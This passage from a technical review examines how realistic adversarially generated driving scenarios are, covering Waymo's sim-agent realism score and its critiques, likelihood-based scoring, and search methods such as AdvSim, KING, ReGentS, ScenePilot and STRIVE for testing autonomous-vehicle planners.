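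The 2025 version added the red-light measure and restricted the time-to-collision measure to vehicles. According to its *Challenges* page, Waymo is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboard remains open. The table shows some of the test scores from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026).

| Traffic | Motion | Interaction | Map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 | 0.3985 |
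| VBD (diffusion model) | 0.4169 | 0.7819 | 0.8137 | 0.7200 |
| TrajTok | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9207 | 0.7852 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.4940 | 0.8109 | 0.9194 | 0.7855 |
| The log itself | 0.5565 | 0.8576 | 0.9593 | 0.8330 |

The totals are consistent with weights of 20% for motion, 45% for interaction and 35% for map use. Collisions and leaving the road are yes-or-no measures that count for 25% each, so together they make up half the score.

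Even a perfect copy of the log scores only 0.833, because the histograms pool all the time steps. If a car stands still for eight seconds, every speed falls in one bin and its speed score is close to 1. If a car pulls away from a light and spends equal time in ten speed bins, each logged speed has a probability of 0.1, so its speed score is 0.1 even when all 32 simulations copy it exactly. Montali and colleagues pooled the steps so that a simulated driver could do the same things as the recorded one at slightly different times. As a result, the score has the same weakness as other histograms. Collisions would lower it in the time-shift example, but the follower that brakes too early would barely change it.

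Varied simulations also score higher. In the 2023 results, one prediction model scored 0.338 when all 32 simulations repeated its most likely forecast, and 0.421 when it sampled different ones. This is reasonable because real drivers vary, but a varied set of simulations can still include implausible ones. If 1% of a model's simulations are nonsense, the other 99% still cover the recorded future, so every probability in the histograms keeps at least about 99% of its value. A total score of 0.785 would therefore fall by at most 0.008, to 0.777, even though a tester searching through 10,000 of the model's simulations would have about 100 nonsensical ones among them.

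The scores also miss how well simulated traffic reacts to the ego vehicle. Because the traffic model controls the ego vehicle too, it can coordinate everyone's movements, which it can't do when an outside planner is driving. *ReactSim-Bench* tests this case with 2,636 scenarios in which the ego vehicle follows a fixed path different from the recorded one. It uses drivable paths, selected by hand so that other road users could reasonably avoid a crash. Under log replay, 83% of the scenarios contain a collision with the ego vehicle. The benchmark scores reactions by counting violations because there's no recording of how people would have responded.

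### Cornelisse's critique

Cornelisse argues that the Waymo score partly rewards traffic models for copying labelling errors. If a recorded car appears to collide because its labelled bounding box is wrong, the simulated car scores well only by colliding too. To measure the effect, Cornelisse took the recorded trajectories from 5,000 scenarios and set every collision and road departure to zero. This error-free driver scored 0.72, which would rank 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

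The ranking may be too harsh. Collisions and off-road driving each count for 25% of the score, so getting 4.2% of the collision labels and 16.3% of the off-road labels "wrong" should lower it by about 0.01 and 0.04. If the leaderboard's scenes have similar error rates, an error-free driver would score roughly 0.78 instead of 0.833, which is close to the leaders. The 5,000 scenarios came from the training data, where even exact copies may score lower.

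Still, 0.05 is large compared with the differences between good models. Xiao, Feng and Yan list SMART, an earlier model in the same family, at 0.7814, only 0.004 below SMART-R1. Small gains near the top could come from learning to reproduce errors in the labels. The risk is greater when models are trained to raise the score, as in *RLFTSim* (2026), which uses it as the reward when fine-tuning a traffic model by reinforcement learning.

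Cornelisse also tested how repeated collisions affect the score, starting with exact copies of clean recordings, which scored 0.82. Adding one collision to each of the 32 simulations lowered the score by the full 25%, to 0.57. Adding a collision at every time step of a single simulation barely changed the score, because it depends on whether each simulation contains a collision, not on how many it contains.

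A higher overall realism score doesn't guarantee fewer collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest score, 0.755, collided more often than models that scored about 0.725 and had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves.

Cornelisse proposes taking collisions and road departures out of the realism score and treating them as hard limits. This makes sense for ordinary traffic, but Montali and colleagues caution that distracted drivers exist and that a bad planner should sometimes collide with simulated people. Removing every collision would remove the part of the distribution that a safety test needs. However, if nearly all the collisions in the Waymo data are labelling errors, a simulator that matches them still won't reproduce real collisions.

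### Likelihood under a learned model

Some learned traffic models can compute the probability of a given scenario as well as generate new ones. The tester can then use the negative log-likelihood,

−log p_θ(Y | X, M),

where θ stands for the model's learned parameters. The model typically assigns a probability to each step given the steps before it, and the logarithms add up to a score for the whole scenario. Lower is supposed to mean more plausible. Unlike a histogram, this can take into account the order of events and how the cars respond to each other. Rempe and colleagues, for example, use a related score to keep their search close to ordinary traffic.

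A good score does not prove that a scenario is plausible, though. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this problem in image models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained several kinds of generative model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than new photographs of animals and vehicles, partly because the pixels in the house-number images vary less.

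The same thing can happen with motion because, as with the most likely failures in adaptive stress testing, a trajectory can have a high density and still be rare. Suppose a model treats a car's 80 accelerations as independent Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and suppose that real cars in this traffic do drive that way. Compared with the highest possible value, the log-likelihood of a trajectory is

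−½ · Σ a_t².

Real trajectories have an average log density of −40 under the model. Trajectories with accelerations half as large average −10, so their density is e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times higher, even though practically no real car drives that smoothly.

One remedy is to compare the score with those of logs that the model didn't train on, and to reject values that are too high as well as too low. In this example, most real trajectories score between about −53 and −27, so the unnaturally smooth car's −10 would stand out. But this check can miss a trajectory whose faults cancel out. If the smooth car also makes a single jolt of 7.7 m/s², the jolt lowers its score by about 30, back to −40.

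These examples assume that the model is right about real traffic. Its estimates are least reliable where it has few logs to learn from, and a search for dangerous scenarios with high likelihood will tend to find ones whose likelihood the model overestimates. Scoring the results with a separately trained model is a better test than using the one that guided the search, although both models' training data may have the same gaps.

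### Synthetic crashes and real ones

All these measures compare simulated traffic mainly with ordinary driving. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, instead compares simulated crashes with real ones. The simulated crashes are 1,049 collisions from DeepScenario, a public dataset that search methods produced by running the Apollo driving software in a simulator. The real crashes come from 282 reports that companies filed in California about collisions that happened while the vehicles were driving themselves.

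They used the five attributes available for both sets: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision. The table gives some of the largest differences.

| | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Dark, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

The differences in weather and lighting come largely from the search settings, which used rain and darkness in about half of the scenarios. DeepScenario also had no cyclists or unusual road conditions such as roadworks. The real figures are also biased, because the companies decided when and where to test, and the reports don't include how many miles they drove in each condition.

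Song and colleagues then measured the distance from each synthetic crash to the nearest real one, with a much more favourable result. After removing duplicates, they found that 17 of the 24 distinct synthetic crashes exactly matched a real one, and concluded that the two sets were similar. This is weak evidence of realism, because DeepScenario's two kinds of weather, two kinds of lighting and six types of collision allow only 24 combinations, and all 24 occurred. Removing duplicates also discards the frequencies, so a set in which nearly every crash involved a pedestrian in the rain could get the same result.

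None of the five attributes describes how the vehicles moved. A rear-end collision on a dry road in daylight counts as a match whether the car behind braked late or accelerated at 50 m/s². Song and colleagues also could not replay the scenarios, because the simulator's maker had stopped supporting it. They instead reconstructed each crash from six snapshots half a second apart, and in 122 cases no snapshot showed the vehicles touching.

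*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares behaviour in real and generated crashes using the distributions of reaction time, response time and braking severity. It reports that its generated crashes reproduce realistic human responses. Reaction time depends on the order in which two road users act, so such a comparison could reveal a following vehicle that brakes before the one ahead.

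## Limiting perturbations by vehicle physics and the road

Testers apply realism scores after generating a scenario. They can also restrict the search from the start, and the oldest way is to allow only motion that a vehicle could produce on the given road. As in the later attacks on trajectory predictors, the search changes acceleration and curvature instead of positions, and a vehicle model computes the path. The tester then rejects or penalises any result in which the altered car leaves the road or hits another road user.

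### The kinematic bicycle model

The usual vehicle model merges the two wheels on each axle into one, which turns the car into a bicycle, and assumes that the wheels never slip sideways. The car has a position (x, y), a heading θ, a speed v and a path curvature κ. In each time step dt these change as follows:

x(t + dt) = x(t) + v(t) · cos θ(t) · dt

y(t + dt) = y(t) + v(t) · sin θ(t) · dt

θ(t + dt) = θ(t) + v(t) · κ(t) · dt

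v(t + dt) = v(t) + a(t) · dt

κ(t + dt) = κ(t) + c(t) · dt

The search varies the acceleration a and the rate of change of curvature c. Some versions use the steering angle φ instead, which gives the curvature κ = tan φ / L, where L is the distance between the axles.

Under these equations, a car moves only in the direction it faces and cannot turn while stationary. The equations do not model tyres, so the tester also has to set limits.

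### How AdvSim searches

*AdvSim*, from Uber's self-driving division and the University of Toronto, combined these parts in 2021. It works on six-second windows of recorded traffic, chosen because the ego vehicle had other vehicles close to its possible paths:

1. The program picks the vehicle nearest the ego vehicle and draws 200,000 random trajectories for it from the bicycle model.
2. It deletes every trajectory that leaves the road, hits another road user, or hits the ego vehicle on its recorded path. If fewer than 100 remain, it tries the next nearest vehicle.
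3. An optimiser proposes a starting state and a sequence of controls. The bicycle model turns them into a trajectory, and the program replaces this with the closest trajectory left over from step 2. Mathematicians call this a projection onto the feasible set.
4. A simulator edits the recorded lidar (laser scanner) data to show the vehicle in its new positions. The driving system receives one second of this data and plans the next five.
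5. The plan scores higher the more it collides and the further it strays from what the human driver did. The optimiser uses the score to choose its next proposal, and after 75 attempts the program keeps the highest-scoring trajectory.

The limits are ±2 m/s² for acceleration, ±3 m/s² for sideways acceleration and ±0.2 per metre for curvature. The limit on sideways acceleration rules out impossibly sharp turns at motorway speeds, which a fixed curvature limit would allow. The starting state can change much more, by up to 5 m in position, 5 m/s in speed and 45 degrees in heading.

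The optimiser treats the driving system as a black box and uses only the score for each attempt. The main experiments used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next attempt. In a comparison on one driving system, Bayesian optimisation produced collisions in 28.5% of scenes with 75 attempts, while a genetic algorithm reached 23.3% with 1,600.

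The imitation planner mentioned earlier was the least affected of the four systems tested. Collision rates for the other three rose from 14.5% to 42.2%, from 12.1% to 31.6% and from 8.5% to 32.0%. The average over all four rose from 13.9% to 32.8%, about 2.4 times as high. The paper's text gives the increase as over 200%, but the figures in its table give 136%.

These results are open-loop, so the ego vehicle could not correct its first plan. This may also be why the systems collided so often in unaltered scenes. The unaltered vehicles replay their logs and cannot react to the ego vehicle, which may explain one illustrated case in which the ego vehicle changes lanes to avoid a reversing bus and a car hits it from behind.

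Retraining the last of the four systems on AdvSim scenarios lowered its collision rate on new AdvSim scenarios from 32.0% to 17.7%. Retraining it on difficult recorded scenes, without perturbation, lowered the rate to 21.1%, which suggests that the altered scenes added about 3.4 percentage points of improvement.

### The recorded path as a guaranteed way out

In step 2, AdvSim removes any trajectory that would hit the ego vehicle on its recorded path. Every remaining scenario is solvable, because the ego vehicle can drive exactly as the human did. The recorded drive also remains a usable example for retraining.

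The drawback is that AdvSim can never create a situation in which the human would have had to drive differently. In the earlier example, a car brakes in front of a follower that repeats its log. The follower hits the car, although an attentive driver would slow down in time. If the follower is the ego vehicle, AdvSim deletes the braking car's trajectory, even if the braking is gentle. AdvSim therefore mostly tests whether a planner reacts badly to something it could have ignored, and doesn't test whether the planner reacts when it has to.

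*RiskStage* (2026) reverses the rule. It keeps an altered trajectory only if it hits the ego vehicle on its recorded path and the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash by responding differently. It searches for such a response by trying combinations of speed change and sideways movement that stay on the road, avoid all other traffic and respect the vehicle's limits. But the response may begin as soon as the other car starts its manoeuvre, whereas a real driver would need a moment to notice.

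### Following the slope through the vehicle model

Black-box search becomes inefficient when there are many controls. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) altered up to four vehicles over 20 seconds at four steps a second, with two controls per vehicle at each step, for a total of up to 640 values. Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues noticed that the gradient of the loss with respect to all these values can be computed at once through the bicycle model.

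If the acceleration at step k increases by Δa, the car's position along a straight road at a later step n changes by

(n − k − 1) · dt² · Δa.

At four steps a second, increasing acceleration by 1 m/s² for one step moves the car about 2.4 m further along after ten seconds. The chain rule gives similar expressions for steering, so a program can calculate how each control affects the distance between two cars and adjust all the controls together.

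The exact slope would also include the ego vehicle's reactions to each change, which requires differentiating through the planner and the simulated sensors. KING instead treats the ego vehicle's path as fixed when computing the slope, although the vehicle still reacts in every simulation. With equal computing time, this shortcut produced collisions in 82.5% of cases, compared with 79.2% for the exact slope. It also works with simulators and planners that aren't differentiable.

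KING minimises the sum of three terms: the distance from the ego vehicle to the nearest altered car, a penalty when altered cars come too close to each other, and a penalty for leaving the road. A collision counts only if every altered car stayed on the road and none hit another. Under the same rules, the best black-box method, an evolutionary algorithm, succeeded in 68.3% of cases, and plain random search in 66.7%. Random search's high success rate suggests that the planner was easy to crash. In dense traffic with hand-written scenarios, the planner already collided on 17.5% of routes.

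A rule-based expert driver with perfect information about the other cars could not avoid a collision in around 20% of the scenarios. Many of the other collisions may have depended on exact timing. After generating the scenarios, Hanselmann and colleagues kept the altered trajectories fixed and retrained the planner. Extra training on ordinary traffic alone cut its collision rate on held-out KING scenarios from 100% to 57%, so a slightly different driving style was enough to avoid many of the collisions. Adding KING scenarios to the training cut the rate to 29% and more than halved the collision rate on the hand-written routes, to 8.1%.

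### Why the slope produces strange driving

KING's traffic came from CARLA, a driving simulator. In *ReGentS*, Yin, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to real recordings from the Waymo data, with up to 32 road users in a scene. They found that cars ahead of the ego vehicle sometimes swerved left and right for no apparent reason, and many cars behind it ran into it.

The swinging comes from the geometry of the loss. Let α be the direction from the ego vehicle to the other car, and θ the other car's heading. If the other car travels a short distance s, turning it slightly changes its distance from the ego vehicle at a rate of about

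s · sin(α − θ).

Suppose the other car is ahead, 3 degrees to the left of the ego vehicle's line of travel, and is heading 5 degrees to the left. Then α − θ is −2 degrees, so turning further left reduces the distance, because a car that turns away makes less progress up the road. The update might change its heading to 6 degrees to the left, where each further degree reduces the distance more. Braking would have brought the cars together naturally. Noise in the recorded headings is enough to start this turning, and every step satisfies the bicycle model.

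Yin and colleagues added three rules. The first cancels the steering update for a car ahead that has turned away like this for much of the scenario. The second prevents changes to cars that spend most of the scenario in a 45-degree sector behind the ego vehicle. The third prevents changes to stationary cars, on which the search tended to get stuck.

Yin and colleagues tested KING and ReGentS on 200 recorded scenarios. The planner crashed in 51 of them before any alteration. In the other 149, KING caused a crash in 49% and ReGentS in 60%, so the rules don't make crashes harder to find. The only evidence that they lead to better driving and fewer unavoidable crashes is illustrated examples, since Yin and colleagues did not count either. Leaving out the cars behind can also hide real planner mistakes, as SimNet's reactive traffic did.

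### Testing whether a crash was avoidable

A tester can check whether a crash is avoidable by putting another driver in the ego vehicle and rerunning the altered scene, instead of guessing from the geometry. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) uses an expert driving program for this. Cui and colleagues use a learned planner, and found that ADV-BMT, the generator with the most collisions in their comparison, produced mainly crashes that this planner could not avoid either.

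If the substitute escapes, the scenario is solvable, at least in that simulation, but a crash doesn't prove it unsolvable, because a better driver or one with more freedom to maneuver might have escaped. In the tests against the UN model of a careful driver, for example, Xiao and colleagues let the substitute brake but kept it on the ego vehicle's original path. It avoided only 57.5% of the collisions their method generated at German roundabouts, compared with 88.7% in city traffic, partly because braking alone helps less when another car comes from the side.

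*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the vehicle's physical limits to calculate whether a crash is avoidable. It aims for scenarios where a crash is almost physically unavoidable, but not quite, because a crash there suggests a fault in the planner. *FREA* has a similar aim, but learns from driving data which situations the ego vehicle can recover from. Ruan and colleagues object that this confuses the limits of one driving system with the limits of physics.

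Their calculation begins with the gap a following car needs if both cars brake as hard as they can:

v_r² / (2a_r) − v_f² / (2a_f).

Here v_r and a_r are the speed and maximum braking of the rear car, and v_f and a_f are those of the front car. A second formula covers cases where the gap would close before the cars stop. Any distance that steering could gain before impact then raises the score. A crash counts as unavoidable if the score is below zero.

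The results depend on how hard the cars are assumed to brake. Ruan and colleagues use 3 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 4 m/s² for the other car. In the harmless motorway cut-in described at the start, with speeds of 25 and 22 m/s, the ego vehicle would then need a gap of 43.7 m, but it had only 40 m. If both cars could brake at 6.5 m/s², it would need 10.8 m. Assuming weak brakes makes the score stricter than physics requires, while assuming that drivers react instantly makes it more lenient. At 25 m/s, a car travels 25 m during one second of reaction time.

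A reinforcement-learning agent drives the other vehicle. When the avoidability score falls below a threshold, or is about to, training pushes the agent back towards solvable situations. Otherwise, it pushes the agent towards situations in which a second network predicts a crash. For each route, Ruan and colleagues kept the ten most dangerous of 3,000 training runs and replayed them with three planners. The planners crashed in 89.3% of the replays, compared with 83.1% for the next best method, ChatScene, and 58.6% for AdvSim.

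The three planners each received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the vehicle's speed, its rate of turning, and whether another vehicle was in front. Such a planner can't detect a car coming from the side, so its crashes are poor evidence about driving close to the physical limit. In a smaller test that included better planners, Ruan and colleagues used both KING and ScenePilot to generate 100 left turns across oncoming traffic against CARLA's built-in Autopilot, then replayed them with seven planners.

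| Planner | Crashes with KING | Crashes with ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot (the one attacked) | 9% | 11% |
| AIM-BEV | 0% | 15% |
| TransFuser | 4% | 16% |
| BehaviorAgent | 77% | 77% |
| TD3 (four inputs) | 20% | 57% |
| SAC (four inputs) | 60% | 79% |
| PPO (four inputs) | 96% | 88% |

ScenePilot's scenarios transferred better to the two planners that learned by imitation, AIM-BEV and TransFuser. Neither method caused many crashes against Autopilot itself, and the difference between 9 and 11 could easily be due to chance.

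The threshold also gives a rough measure of how serious a failure is, because a planner that crashes at a higher threshold had more room to avoid the crash. With the threshold between 0 and 0.1, where the ego vehicle has almost no way to avoid a collision, 37.6% of training runs ended in a crash. The rate fell to 10.7% between 0.2 and 0.3, and to zero at 0.35.

Retraining one of the planners on ScenePilot scenarios cut its crash rate on new routes from 85.4% to 7.2%, while retraining it on ChatScene scenarios cut the rate to 13.4%. Long retraining can teach a planner to simply stop, so Ruan and colleagues picked the version with the fewest collisions among those that completed more than 30% of the route, a threshold that a very cautious planner could still meet.

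### A pointless swerve is physically possible

Suppose a car travels beside the ego vehicle at 15 m/s, with 1.8 m between their sides, and steers towards it as sharply as AdvSim's control limits allow. The car makes contact after about 1.2 seconds, without exceeding 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration or leaving the road. AdvSim would reject this trajectory because it hits the recorded path, but the trajectory breaks none of KING's rules. An avoidability check might also remove it. If the car took three seconds to cross the gap, the ego vehicle could brake and escape, so the scenario would pass that check, even though drivers don't normally steer into a car they can see.

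Tighter limits would not solve this, because they would also exclude real emergency maneuvers. AdvSim's acceleration limit of ±2 m/s² already rules out the hard braking that drivers do every day. A driver who swerves to avoid a fallen ladder may make the same control inputs as one who swerves for no reason.

A search can also exploit the ego vehicle's attempt to escape. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) normally fixes the other car's manoeuvre first and then works out the ego vehicle's response. When the program solved for both together, the other car began to counter the response by moving earlier and braking harder. In 41% of cut-in attempts, it hit an ego vehicle that did not react, compared with at most 1% when its manoeuvre was fixed first, although the instructions required only an unsafe gap. The avoidability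 check is stricter than most, since the ego vehicle may respond only after a delay and, if it stays in its lane, brake at no more than 8 m/s². Every accepted scenario passed this check, including those in which the other car countered the response.

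## Searching inside a learned traffic model

A simulated car can swerve into its neighbour for no reason and still pass every physical check. To exclude such behaviour, a tester needs a description of how people drive, which a model trained on driving logs can supply. STRIVE, a method by Rempe and colleagues, builds its search around such a model. It represents each vehicle's future as a list of numbers that a trained neural network converts into a trajectory, and the search changes those numbers instead of positions or controls. Later work has built on STRIVE. *LD-Scene* (2025), for example, reuses its network and adds a diffusion model.

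### Encoder, prior and decoder

The traffic model is a conditional variational autoencoder. It estimates the data distribution in two parts:

p(Y | X, M) = ∫ p(Y | Z, X, M) · p(Z | X, M) dZ.

Z contains one latent vector of 32 numbers for each vehicle. These numbers represent what the past and the map don't determine, such as whether a driver is about to turn. To sample a future, the program draws Z and computes the trajectories from it. *TrafficSim* (Suo, Regalado and colleagues, 2021) had already simulated traffic this way, and STRIVE's model builds on it.

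The model has an encoder, a prior and a decoder. The encoder takes the past, the map and the recorded future, and outputs latents that describe that future. The prior takes only the past and the map, so it outputs a range of possible latents, given as a mean and a standard deviation for each of a vehicle's 32 numbers. The decoder turns latents back into motion, half a second at a time. At each step it combines information about all the vehicles to compute an acceleration and a change in turning rate for each one, and a kinematic bicycle model then computes the new positions. Because the decoder uses information about all the vehicles, it can slow a car when a changed latent makes the car ahead brake, which log replay can't do.

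Training minimises the sum

reconstruction error + 0.004 · KL(encoder‖prior) + collision penalties.

The reconstruction error is small if the decoder can recover the recorded future from the encoder's latents. The Kullback-Leibler term pulls the distribution of those latents towards the prior. The penalties apply to futures sampled from the prior in which vehicles hit each other or leave the road.

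The decoder and a penalty on improbable latent vectors together restrict the search, because the decoder has learned to turn probable vectors into ordinary driving. The length of the vectors doesn't restrict it. The recordings come from nuScenes, with two snapshots a second, so a six-second future has 12 steps. With two controls per step, 24 numbers are enough to describe anything the bicycle model can do, and the latent vector has 32.

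### The search

STRIVE first finds latents that reproduce the recorded scene. It then repeats three steps 200 times:

1. The decoder turns the latents into trajectories, and the planner drives among them.
2. The program updates a stand-in for the planner, described below.
3. The program adjusts the latents of all the other vehicles to reduce the loss

L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll.

L_adv draws other vehicles towards the ego vehicle:

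L_adv = Σ_i Σ_t δ_it · ‖y_it − ŷ_t‖².

Here y_it is the position of vehicle i at step t, and ŷ_t is the position of the ego vehicle. The weights δ_it add up to 1 and are proportional to e^(−distance), with distance in metres. If one car comes within 5 m of the ego vehicle and another within 8 m, the closer one gets about 20 times the weight. The search can therefore select an adversary as it runs, whereas AdvSim picks one in advance. Vehicles behind the ego vehicle get no weight, which discourages deliberate rear-end crashes.

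L_prior is the negative log-likelihood of the latents under the prior, so it penalises behaviour to which the model assigns low probability. L_init penalises the squared distance from the latents of the recorded scene. L_coll penalises altered vehicles for hitting each other or leaving the road.

Reducing this loss efficiently requires calculating how each latent affects the distance to the ego vehicle. That effect depends on the planner, which may be code that can't be differentiated. STRIVE therefore gives the ego vehicle a latent vector too, and adjusts it so that the decoded trajectory closely matches the planner's. The decoder is differentiable, so the program can calculate gradients through it instead of through the planner. For a rule-based planner, the final mismatch averaged 1.23 m. Generating a scenario with ten vehicles took six to seven minutes. Estimating the gradients by rerunning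 the planner was about 40 times slower.

The stand-in matches the path the planner just drove, but it uses a model of human drivers to predict how the planner would react to a change in traffic. If the planner reacts differently, the gradients can lead the search in the wrong direction until the next update.

Rempe and colleagues then run a further search to check whether the ego vehicle could avoid a collision. They hold the other vehicles to their altered trajectories and adjust the ego vehicle's latents to find a collision-free trajectory that is still likely under the prior. If the search fails, they discard the scenario.

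This search uses the whole future of the scene, so it can avoid dangers that no driver could yet see. In one example, the ego vehicle doesn't enter the roundabout where the crash would happen. The search also misses some ways to avoid a crash. Rempe and colleagues tried hundreds of settings of their rule-based planner on the altered scenes. On average, 29.8% of the settings avoided the crash in scenes where the search had found a solution, compared with 11.8% in scenes where it had found none.

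### Results on two planners

Rempe and colleagues started from 1,200 recorded sequences and kept only those in which a collision looked achievable, fewer than 500. They tested STRIVE on a rule-based planner that replanned five times a second and on a replay of the recorded ego trajectory. STRIVE caused collisions in 27.4% of scenes for the rule-based planner, compared with 1.2% before it altered them, and in 43.7% for the replay. It found an ego trajectory that would have avoided the collision in 86.8% of the rule-based planner's collisions and 82.4% of the replay's.

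Head-on collisions were the most common type, probably because the replayed car never reacts and the rule-based planner can't change lanes. The planner's inability to change lanes is a real fault, which the scenarios exposed. Tuning the planner on a mixture of ordinary and altered scenes reduced its collision rate on held-out STRIVE scenarios from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it on ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. Adding a separate set of parameters for dangerous situations removed the increase on ordinary scenes and still cut the rate on STRIVE scenarios to 54.3%. The STRIVE percentages would fit a test set of only 35 scenarios, so the difference between 51.4% and 54.3% could be a single crash.

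Rempe and colleagues tested what the learned model contributed by comparing STRIVE with an AdvSim-style search, which changed one car's accelerations through a bicycle model. The table covers the 139 scenes in which both methods caused a collision.

| | Bicycle-model search | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's average acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Adversary touches non-drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
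| Distance to nearest recorded trajectory | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Negative log-likelihood of adversary's latents | 963 | 323 |
| Way out found | 73.4% | 83.5% |

STRIVE does better on every row, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The likelihood comes from STRIVE's own traffic model, and STRIVE's search already optimizes for it. The difference in contact with non-drivable areas is 23 scenes against 15, which could be chance. STRIVE's 10.8% is also close to the 10.6% that Rempe and colleagues measured for ordinary samples from the traffic model, so much of that contact may come from the model itself.

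The acceleration result is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on the learned model and the bicycle search also penalised high accelerations. But STRIVE's driving may be gentler partly because it could move whichever car was best placed, while the bicycle search had to use one car chosen beforehand.

The ego vehicle in this comparison only replayed its log, so it never braked or swerved to avoid a collision, and the adversary could hit it without a drastic maneuver. Rempe and colleagues left the rule-based planner out of the comparison because the bicycle search would have taken hours per scenario. In STRIVE's collisions with that planner, the adversary's average acceleration was 1.30 m/s², and it touched non-drivable ground in 13.3% of cases. The scenes differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the adversary drives more roughly when the planner reacts.

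### The relaxed prior

The recordings used for training contained no collisions, and the training penalties discouraged the model from producing any. Rempe and colleagues found that a strong L_prior therefore made it difficult for any vehicle to hit the planner, so they weakened it for the vehicle most likely to crash. The weight of L_prior falls from 1 for vehicles far from the ego vehicle to 0.005 for a vehicle that has all of the weight in L_adv, and the weight of L_init falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

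To see how much this allows, suppose there are ten vehicles, every latent number has a standard deviation of 1, and the recorded latents lie at the prior's mean. Moving all 32 of one car's numbers by four standard deviations makes its behaviour extremely unlikely. With the full weights, L_prior and L_init together add about 51 to the loss. L_adv has a weight of 2, so if δ is concentrated entirely on one moment, the move lowers the total loss only if it brings the car from 6 m away to about 3.2 m. With the relaxed weights, the added loss is about 2.7, and moving the car 11 cm closer is enough.

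The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* describes STRIVE's prior as constraining the search to realistic behaviour. This is fair for the surrounding traffic, but much less so for the car that causes the crash, whose realism matters most. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested STRIVE in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* and also suspect that its prior is too weak.

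There is a reasonable argument for relaxing the prior, since a strict one, like any test of resemblance to the logs, would exclude real crashes along with unrealistic behavior. But a relaxed prior allows both. The bicycle model still keeps the adversary's motion smooth, but that doesn't exclude the pointless swerve, which is also smooth.

Rempe and colleagues tested how much the relaxation mattered by removing parts of the objective. The table gives the results for the rule-based planner, with one more part removed in each row after the first. The realism figures cover only the collisions that each version caused.

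| Objective | Collisions | Way out found | Adversary's acceleration | Touches non-drivable area | Negative log-likelihood, adversary | Negative log-likelihood, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 27.4% | 86.8% | 1.30 m/s² | 13.3% | 556 | 365 |
| Without L_init | 34.6% | 80.1% | 1.40 m/s² | 18.3% | 612 | 7 |
| Prior at full strength for every vehicle | 30.5% | 76.1% | 1.34 m/s² | 14.2% | 110 | 3 |
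| All vehicles drawn to the planner equally | 45.9% | 58.1% | 2.01 m/s² | 26.4% | 231 | 128 |

Restoring the prior to full strength lowered the collision rate only from 34.6% to 30.5%, still above the rate for the full objective. So relaxing the prior may have been less necessary than Rempe and colleagues thought, at least without L_init. They say the full-strength prior produces collisions in more typical traffic, and that the choice depends on what the tester wants.

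The likelihood column is harder to interpret. Without the relaxation, the adversary's negative log-likelihood fell from 612 to 110, yet its acceleration hardly changed. The other vehicles' scores suggest why. Their negative log-likelihood averages 365 when L_init holds them near the latents of their recorded driving, but falls to 7 when L_init is removed. Real driving therefore seems to score much worse under this model than driving that the search has made artificially typical.

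One likely cause is the way STRIVE finds latents for recorded motion. The fitting step gives an exact match far more weight than a probable latent. The score measures how probable the chosen latent is, but a more probable one might have decoded to nearly the same trajectory. The 323 and 963 in the earlier comparison have the same problem, so the gap between them doesn't show that one set of trajectories is that much more realistic than the other.

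The prior can also be too strict. Rempe and colleagues report that STRIVE has difficulty making a parked car pull out, an everyday manoeuvre that is rare in the training data. In other scenes, the adversary cuts across non-drivable ground to reach the ego vehicle, usually because no other car is in a position to hit it. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) attributes this kind of behaviour to objectives that only minimise distance and do not account for what would make a collision plausible in a given scene.

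### Latents that match no recording

Even a full-strength prior would not guarantee sensible output. The reconstruction error trains the decoder only on latents that the encoder produces from recordings. A search can reach latents that are probable under the prior but not near the encoding of any recording.

Suppose cars at a T-junction turn left or right equally often, and one latent number determines which. The prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The encoder places left turns around −0.95 and right turns around +0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.31. The prior density is highest at 0, but the density of encoded recordings there is only about 1/34 of the prior's.

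Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, derives what a decoder does in such a gap. If training minimises squared error, the best output at a latent value z is an average of the possible outputs:

f(z) = r_L(z) · Y_L + r_R(z) · Y_R,

where Y_L and Y_R are the typical left and right turns, and r_L and r_R are the probabilities that a recording encoded at z turned left or right. At zero both are one half, so the decoder produces the average of the two turns, which is the path into the building described earlier. L_prior would reward this, because zero is the most probable latent.

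Small search steps don't avoid the problem, since any continuous path from one cluster to the other crosses the gap. Kalinin calculates that, for a range of typical settings, 5 to 15% of a straight path's length lies in each such transition. The theory assumes an ideal decoder, and most of the examples are images. STRIVE's decoder also takes the map as input and has learned to keep cars on the road, which should help at a T-junction. It would help less with a blend of overtaking and staying behind, where the car might straddle two lanes without leaving the road.

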